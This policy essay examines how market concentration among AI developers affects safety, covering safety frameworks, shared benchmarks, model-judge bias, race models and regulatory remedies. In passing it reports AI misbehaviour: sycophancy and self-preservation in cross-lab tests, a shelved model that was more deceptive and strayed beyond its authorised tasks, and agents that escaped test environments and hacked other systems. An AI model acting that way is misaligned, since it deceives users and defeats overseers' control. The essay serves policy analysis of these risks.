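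CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Closed AI models avoid this problem. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI restored the previous version within days, and users didn't have to install anything. But restoring a model doesn't undo actions the faulty version took as an agent, such as deleting files or sending payments, and each customer has to deal with the consequences separately.

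Customers also depend on the supplier to admit the fault and fix it. While they wait, they can switch to a good rival if there is one. Otherwise, they have to put up with the fault or stop using AI for the task.

How a developer releases updates may matter as much as its market share. A developer that serves everyone but tries each update on 1% of users first would expose only that 1% to a fault that shows up quickly. A developer that serves a fifth of users and updates them all at once would expose that entire fifth. Gradual release gives much less protection against faults that take months to appear, because by then every user has the update.

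## How evaluations and safety standards become common

Developers test their models before release to find faults before users do. These tests also have a network effect, because one model's result means little until other models have taken the same test. If ten developers use the same test, readers can compare 45 pairs of models, and an eleventh developer would add ten more. If the ten split evenly between two tests, readers can compare only 20 pairs.

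A popular test benefits the people who read its results, such as regulators, researchers and customers choosing between models. It also attracts complements, including software to run it and human experts' scores for comparison. A developer can easily use two tests at once, because running a test usually costs far less than training a model. Developers can therefore converge on the same tests and reports while their customers stay divided among GPT, Claude and Gemini.

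### Safety frameworks with the same headings

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, explains how it tests for them and promises safeguards if it finds them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025.

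| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model's parameters | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
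| Testing that draws out the model's full capabilities | 7 |

Every company promises safeguards, oversight and updates. Fewer say when they would stop, and only seven commit to elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Without it, a low score on a test of dangerous skills may just mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

The frameworks also share a structure, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". The developer commits to a certain action if a model reaches a certain capability. Companies commonly test the model first, then add safeguards and assess the risk that remains.

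But the companies agree much more on the headings than on what to write under them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would cause, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no threshold. It called the right threshold unclear in version 2.2 of its policy and dropped the category in version 3.0, released in February 2026. METR's comparison used version 2.2 and listed cyber operations among the threats the policy covered, so a table of common elements can hide a missing threshold.

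Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into expected harm. They multiply the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $125 million to $225 million. If releasing the model only to vetted customers cut the added harm by 90%, the model would add $12.5 million.

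This makes different companies' thresholds comparable, but the results depend on numbers that nobody knows well, and Anterola and colleagues chose many of their numbers for illustration. They found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they instead propose a threshold based on how fast AI is progressing, which fits the wording of all three companies' policies.

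### The European code of practice

The European Union has done more to standardise the frameworks' content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory must keep a safety framework, normally review it at least once a year, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. It must also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market.

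Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless the developer has already shown it to be as safe as a comparable model or can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises these exceptions.

Several of the code's rules set a minimum without naming a method. For example, signatories must use elicitation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Such a rule can raise standards over time, because if one developer finds a better way to reveal hidden capabilities, the others eventually have to match it. The weakness is that the leading developers largely determine what the state of the art is. Signatories meet with the AI Office in a taskforce to discuss how to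 apply the code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce took up the safety chapter in July 2026.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the main Chinese developers aren't on the list. TechInformed reported that Meta had called the code too restrictive. The code therefore covers most of the leading closed models, but not Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi, which many other products depend on. Developers that don't sign must find another way to show that they meet any obligations they have under the AI Act.

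The code may also influence practice outside Europe. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework too, so a company can save work by writing one document that satisfies both the bill and the code. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, organised much like the European code, that anyone can copy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations worldwide.

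### Testers who work with several developers

Government institutes and other outside evaluators can make practice more uniform without any agreement between developers. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the US and UK institutes jointly tested that model around its release in December 2024. The institutes, by then renamed CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, which let readers compare it directly with American models. That test included a simulated attack, and Anterola and colleagues use results from a similar 32-step attack as evidence about hacking ability. This is a network effect, because each new model tested makes the earlier results more useful.

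METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026, and OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight gpt-oss models in October 2025. FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative* describes a wider pilot in 2026, in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator that sees several competitors' methods can notice when one skips a step that the others take. But a mistake in METR's approach could affect its assessments of all four companies.

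OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic's tests included sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns about misuse. Every model tested except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

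A rival's tests are valuable mainly because they differ from the developer's own. If a developer's tests catch a fault 70% of the time and a rival's tests independently do the same, at least one catches it 91% of the time. If both companies used the same test, the figure would stay at 70%. A rival also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, though two companies that expect to test each other again might be lenient.

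Shared software makes results more comparable, because a score depends on how the tester runs the test. The UK institute publishes a free program called Inspect for this purpose. Without common software, even tests with the same name can differ. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, has 500 problems, but Epoch AI's version uses only the 484 that Epoch has validated on its own systems. A model that solved 400 of the 500 would score 80% on the full test, but could score anywhere from 79.3% to 82.6% on Epoch AI's version, depending on how many of the 16 omitted problems it had solved.

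### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Common tests tend to become less useful over time because developers optimise for them and the questions and answers leak into training data. Everyone who relies on the same test also has the same blind spots. These problems matter more when a test is very popular, as SWE-bench Verified was.

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real issue in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the issue, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many faulty problems, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of its problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connects the new test to the company's safety framework, which tracked how well models could do software work on their own, so the test was also meant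 to warn of risk.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. In others, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%.

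Models already had some knowledge of the problems. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about them, for up to 15 turns each, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. This could happen without any developer cheating, because the problems and their solutions are in public code that many developers train on.

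In a safety test, the effect of such faults depends on what the test measures. A test that marks correct answers as wrong makes a model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous if the test is meant to warn of hacking ability. Leaked answers make the model look more capable, which could cause a false alarm. But if the test measures good behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon, a model that has trained on the questions can look safer than it is.

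OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same. Developers could drop the test fairly easily because a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, already existed, they could report both for a while, and none of them needed a particular score to release a model. OpenAI had also created the test and found leaks in its own model, so its criticism was hard to dismiss as an attack on competitors. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

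Even under these conditions, 18 months passed between the launch and OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also found leaks in the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, although they were rarer and less serious.

A safety test would be harder to abandon if a law or a contract required it. The regulator would have to change the rule, and developers that had passed would have a reason to defend the test. Outsiders would find it harder to audit a test about biological weapons, because publishing the questions could be dangerous.

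### Models that grade other models

SWE-bench marks answers with a program, but no such program can judge medical advice or a reply to a distressed teenager. Experts can, but they are too slow and expensive to read thousands of answers, so researchers often use one model to grade another's answers.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether such judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, each in multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how similar its answers were to each judge's. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers.

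Their measure of similarity allows for the agreement that two independent models would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right. If their answers are independent, they are both right on 36% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 5.3%, so they agree on 41.3%. If they actually agree on 65%, their similarity is (0.65 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or about 0.40. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

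Models more similar to the judge received higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

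The judges may have given similar models higher marks because of shared errors rather than favouritism. A judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give that answer itself, and models with similar training often give the same wrong answers. This is arguably worse for safety than favouritism, because the judge misses exactly the mistakes it would make. Goel and colleagues accept that their results don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Their measure, like Kim and colleagues' baseline, treats all wrong options as equally likely, so it probably overstates how similar the models are.

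Better models may not solve the problem, because more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this pattern among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. In a separate experiment, strong models that learned from weaker models' answers improved more when the two models' mistakes were less alike.

Current models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed it, and all eight models showed this bias. It persisted with or without a list of criteria. The bias was about half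 as large in simulated conversations with patients.

The bias can extend to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open-weight models, with judges that never graded their own answers. Qwen's judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than other families' answers, partly because Qwen's answers were better. To separate bias from answer quality, the study compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than other judges did.

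The researchers also found a more basic fault. When they reversed the order of two answers, a judge chose a different winner 55.4% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using both orders and counting a reversal as a tie, and they can reduce family bias by using judges from several families. The choice of judges changed 18.5% of the results compared with a panel that gave all four families equal weight.

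*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used three leading models as judges and found no strong tendency for them to pass their own families' answers more often. Its comparisons between models also stayed stable under most ways of grading. But its check could have missed a modest bias, because a judge that was lenient towards its own family wouldn't stand out if that family's answers were really worse.

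### A common minimum or a common method

A common minimum is a level every developer has to reach, while a common method makes them all test the same way. Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, but would let any company set a stricter threshold for itself. To see why the distinction matters, suppose any one test passes an unsafe model 20% of the time and fails a safe model 5% of the time, and different tests err independently.

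| Rule | Unsafe model passes | Safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes one common test | 20% | 5% |
| The developer takes five tests and reports the best result | 67% | Almost never |
| The model must pass the common test and one other | 4% | 10% |
| The model must pass all five tests | 0.03% | 23% |

Using a variety of safety tests makes things worse if developers can choose which results count, because they can keep trying tests until an unsafe model passes. Variety helps if the other tests are added to a common one, though it helps less when the tests share weaknesses. Suppose two tests use model graders and each passes an unsafe model 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the model would pass both 4% of the time. If their mistakes correlated at 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for errors by GPT, Claude and Grok, it would pass both about 13% of the time.

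A common minimum can also become the level at which developers stop. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a supplier that must let outsiders inspect its system to a set degree. Inspection costs the supplier money and makes penalties more likely, so the supplier allows only as much as the rule requires. It then reduces harm only as far as the risk of a penalty makes worthwhile. In the paper's example, a system without safeguards has a 60% chance of causing harm. A supplier that meets the requirement and has locked-in customers cuts that chance only to 37%, although eliminating the risk would be best for society.

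In the same model, if customers can't leave at all, raising the required openness from 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of harm from about 42% to 21%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a minimum standard should require tests that reveal a lot.

Safeguards also have a network effect. If four of five equally capable models refuse to help with a cyberattack, an attacker can use the fifth. The first four developers' safeguards achieve much more once the fifth developer adds its own. This is the reverse of Katz and Shapiro's assumption that each additional user adds less to a network than the one before. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's warning that its framework will reduce risk effectively only if other developers provide similar protection. Anthropic justified the February 2026 rewrite of its policy in much the same way, according to GovAI's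 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A common minimum is most valuable in this situation because it applies to the developer that would otherwise do least.

### What a dominant family would change

If one model family took most of the market, its developer's safety policy could become the standard without anyone agreeing to it. Customers might copy the policy's thresholds into their contracts, and evaluators would build their tools for the developer's models first. This could help evaluators study one family in much greater depth and save rivals money by letting them reuse existing tests.

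A dominant developer could change the standard on its own. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's safety policy, from 3.0, released in February 2026, to 3.4. As long as several leading developers have policies, a customer can point to OpenAI's cyberattack threshold and ask Anthropic why version 3.0 had none. If Anthropic dominated the market, fewer people would have reason to make that comparison, and smaller rivals might drop their cyberattack thresholds too. A code with many signatories is slower to change, but no single company can rewrite it.

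The dominant developer's models could also become the standard graders for all models. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models are already the most common graders in medical AI benchmarks. If one family graded every model, its bias would lower rivals' scores. Rivals that trained their models to score well with that grader could also make them more like it, which would make their mistakes harder for it to detect.

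Evaluators would then need judges from outside the dominant family. Some could be open-weight models, but they would have to be good ones. In Goel and colleagues' study, similarity between the judge and the model it was marking generally affected small judges' marks more than large judges' marks.

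## How dominance would change incentives for safety

A developer without close rivals could spend months testing each model before release, but it would also lose few customers if it skipped the tests. The extra time matters most for the danger of rushing to build more powerful AI, and customers' inability to leave matters most for faults in products they already use. Economists have modelled both effects.

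### Racing against close rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

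The winning team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk to make it pointless for the runner-up to cut more corners. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, and one that is 0.9 ahead has a 10% chance. This is the main argument that a secure leader is safer. Lower enmity also helps. At *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6.

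The number of teams also matters. These are the chances of disaster when *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A single team would have nobody to beat and would choose full safety. With five equal teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness rarely deprives it of a success. More teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

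The model fits a race with one finish line better than it fits today's market, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a careless developer in fifth place can also release a dangerous AI system.

### What later models changed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race that lasts months or years. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of leading the market but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's business.

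A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total risk (the monthly risks added together) by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, and *π* is the prize for leading the market, as a share of the industry's value. *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning that prize. With Gan's values for three developers, the threshold is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percentage points. With one developer, it is 0.25 percentage points. The threshold is also 0.25 for several developers under a common rule, because slowing everyone equally doesn't change who wins.

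| Developers | Risk reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25 points | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0 points | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 points | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 points | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* to make three developers race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe with three developers is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The model also includes only harm to the developers, so even a single developer would take more risk than the public might want.

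The safety benefit of being the only developer comes from a secure lead in capability, which a large market share doesn't guarantee, even if customers are locked in. A company with 90% of chatbot users would still have a reason to hurry if a rival with 5% was about to build much more capable AI.

The prospect of dominance could also make the race itself more dangerous. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, and the chance of catastrophe with three developers is 75%. That chance would fall to 49% if early arrival mattered half as much, and rise to 81% if it mattered twice as much. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. Strong network effects and lock-in make a small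 lead more decisive by turning a temporary advantage into a lasting one.

Later work also revised the claim that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that information can reduce risk if it shows that rivals are far apart, or increase it if it shows that they are close. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), secrecy is harmful because rivals see a developer's internal models only after a delay. The longer the delay, the further a developer can get ahead before others respond, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster want to stop if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, each may keep going in the hope that the others will give up first.

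One developer's dominance could make that developer more cautious and its desperate rivals less so. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led people to take more risks in a simplified race where they could choose safe or unsafe development. The result is only suggestive, because people in an experiment have far less at stake than an AI company.

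### Customers who cannot leave

The first argument that dominance harms safety is that customers have less leverage when they find a fault. A hospital that can easily change supplier can demand a repair or compensation and threaten to leave if it gets neither. If changing supplier would take a year, the hospital can't credibly make that threat.

Burnat and Davidson include this threat in their model of a supplier that allows only as much inspection as the rules require. The supplier first decides how much effort to put into reducing harm, and its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs and there is usable evidence, a regulator penalises the supplier and the customer recovers part of its loss. That part is *δ*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the switching cost and *δ* is what the customer could recover if switching were free.

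In the paper's example, where the chance of harm starts at 60% and *δ* is 1, raising the switching cost from 1 to 9 works through the model as follows:

| | Switching cost of 1 | Switching cost of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its loss the customer can recover | 50% | 10% |
| Customer's monitoring effort | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Chance of usable evidence | 26% | 21% |
| Supplier's reduction in the chance of harm | 33 points | 23 points |
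| Remaining chance of harm | 27% | 37% |

A locked-in customer has less to gain from evidence about its supplier, so it monitors less. The supplier is then less likely to pay a penalty, so it makes less effort. It still passes the same formal checks, so its paperwork would look equally good with or without lock-in.

Burnat and Davidson prove that, under their assumptions, a higher switching cost always reduces both the customer's monitoring and the supplier's effort, as long as some risk of harm remains. They also prove that strong enough independent inspection removes the shortfall, no matter how locked in the customer is. But they assume the most important step, that switching costs reduce what a customer can recover, as well as the formulas for harm and evidence. Their numbers are illustrative.

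The assumption about recovery is reasonable for a customer whose main leverage is the threat to leave. It fits less well where a contract or a court guarantees compensation. A locked-in customer might even monitor more, because it has to work around the system's faults. The model leaves out this possibility because monitoring in it only helps the customer recover losses.

The model also leaves out lost sales, the most obvious way that customers punish a supplier. Its customers buy from any supplier that allows the minimum level of inspection, and a safer product wins no extra sales. Including lost sales would probably strengthen the case against lock-in, since locked-in customers can't punish a supplier by switching.

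Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines a different problem, in which one AI provider sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice. The provider may spend too little on safety because the firms keep part of the benefit. For example, if extra safety training costs $6 million and saves the agencies $10 million, but the provider can recover only $5 million of that in higher fees, it won't do the training. Competition between the firms, by contrast, generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

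By the same reasoning, a dominant provider with more bargaining power might invest more. If it could recover 70% of the $10 million, the training would pay for itself. The provider has this incentive only if customers notice the improvement and bear the losses from accidents themselves. Bargaining power gives it no reason to prevent harm to strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks.

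### The release OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

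OpenAI had close rivals when it cancelled the release, so competition doesn't always force a developer to release a model that fails its tests. The decision is weaker evidence that competition has little effect on safety, because OpenAI may have lost little by waiting. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Businesses in Ramp's data spent slightly more on OpenAI's models in October, the month of the cancelled release.

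The faults were also bad for business, because customers don't want an agent that deceives their staff or deletes files without permission, and in a competitive market they can buy another one. OpenAI may therefore have waited partly because its customers could leave. A fault that hurt only outsiders, such as a tendency to help criminals, would be a better test of OpenAI's restraint, especially if it took a year to fix.

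### The lawsuit over slowing down

Developers could reduce the pressure to race by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law makes this risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' public support for slower AI development was an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

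The suit contains allegations, and public statements of support are not the same as a secret deal. But it shows an advantage of dominance. A single leading developer could delay its own model without an agreement, while three equal competitors that agreed to the same delay could be sued.

A competitor could also slow down on its own, but this reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows to the pace set by the rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction expected if all three followed the rule.

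Eleven days after the lawsuit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but Gan cites a law firm's warning that even this may raise antitrust concerns.

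The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan calculates that if every developer raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because developers would use some of the extra safety to go faster. With the same spending and a common limit on speed, it would be about 4%. In this model, cooperation on safety methods is useful but can't replace a limit on speed.

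### Inspecting and suspending a dominant supplier

Regulators would find one developer easier to inspect than several. Suppose a team needs 30 days to examine a new model thoroughly and each developer releases four models a year. One team could examine all of a single developer's models in 120 days. Examining the models from five developers would take 600 days, which is more than one team can do in a year.

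Regulators now have some power to make such inspections. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, roughly OpenAI's rate in mid-2026, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

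A fine grows with the supplier's size, so size alone doesn't weaken it. But a supplier with captive customers can recover some of the fine by raising prices. Suspending the model is a stronger threat, but whether it is credible depends on whether customers have an alternative.

Suppose a fault in a model costs the average customer €300 a month until the developer fixes it. A regulator could suspend the model until then, which would cost a customer €100 a month if a rival's model can take over and €1,000 if it can't. Suspension makes sense in the first case but does more harm than the fault in the second. This is true whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so switching costs limit the regulator more than market share does.

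Market share affects whether rivals have the capacity to replace a suspended supplier. If a regulator suspends a supplier with 20% of the market, its rivals have to handle 25% more work. If the supplier has 80%, they have to handle five times their previous workload, and they may not have enough chips. A dominant supplier that knows this has less reason to fear suspension.

The regulator could suspend only the newest model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its customers could still use older Claude models. A dominant developer could offer the same fallback, as long as the fault didn't affect the whole model family.

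A supplier can also threaten to leave. Tsoy notes that strict safety rules may drive a provider out of the market. Korinek and Vipra think the EU is especially exposed because none of the leading developers is European. They point out that Google and Anthropic both released early models later in Europe than elsewhere. If one developer supplied most European companies, its threat to leave would be much more serious.

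The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's power to inspect would be weakest before a model goes on sale.

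The United States relies on a less formal system. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls it a licensing system in practice, partly because the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw models and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

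The government hasn't published the framework. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics worry the government may be giving some companies a head start. Secret rules favour developers that already know what officials expect, so they could strengthen a leader's position. They also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials treat a dominant supplier more leniently than a small one.

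### What remedies would do for safety

Some policies that promote competition could make AI less safe. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring companies to share data and encouraging them to share research, but either policy could spread dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones. They also warn that open-weight releases, which are good for competition, may become unacceptable if the models pose severe risks.

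Gan reaches a more favourable conclusion about openness in an ideal case where every developer publishes all its findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can use whatever they publish. Policies that help customers switch suppliers are a safer place to start, because they needn't make anyone's AI more capable.

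Burnat and Davidson's example allows a rough comparison of several remedies. The results below for free switching and incident reporting come from solving the model's equations with new values.

| Change to the example | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| None (switching cost of 9) | 37% |
| Switching cost falls to 1 | 27% |
| Switching becomes free | 21% |
| One in five harmful incidents reaches the regulator through a reporting scheme | 19% |
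| Independent inspection raises the supplier's exposure to penalties by 0.42 | 0% |

The reporting result assumes that penalties for reported incidents are as large as other penalties. The inspection result assumes that supplier effort can remove all harm, which is unrealistic. But the comparison suggests that easier switching isn't enough on its own, because a supplier must also expect somebody to discover its faults.

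Customers could leave more easily if suppliers had to export conversations, stored files and an agent's knowledge of a company in a form that rivals can use. This data and memory portability would make both a customer's threat to leave and a regulator's threat to suspend more credible. It could also slow the race, since being first is worth less if customers can move to a later and better model. But if customers move very quickly, developers may feel more pressure to rush each release.

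Narayanan and Kapur want portability rules and clear information about switching costs before customers are locked in. The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes some portability duties on dominant platforms, but Korinek and Vipra note that a company must normally meet the criteria for three years first. An AI supplier could lock in many customers in that time. Goldstein and Salib think the best response to market power in AI is to do nothing for now, because profits encourage innovation. That argument is stronger against price controls than against portability, because portability lets a developer keep its profits as long as customers prefer its product.

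Open standards such as the Model Context Protocol already make it easier to replace one model with another. Common interfaces could also let the same tools for monitoring agents or blocking dangerous actions work with every model, which would help smaller developers that can't afford to build their own. But a flaw in a common interface could expose all of its users, even if they use different models, so an interface that everyone relies on needs independent security testing.

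A hospital that buys models from two suppliers and has tested both can keep working when a regulator suspends one. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) go further, proposing software that sends each question to the most suitable of many models and uses separate models to judge the answers. Many of these researchers work for Martian, which develops such routing software.

A second supplier protects much better against outages and suspensions than against wrong answers, because leading models make many of the same mistakes. The software that chooses between models can also become a single point of failure. Large buyers, including governments, could start by requiring a backup for essential services and switching to it for a day each year to check that it works.

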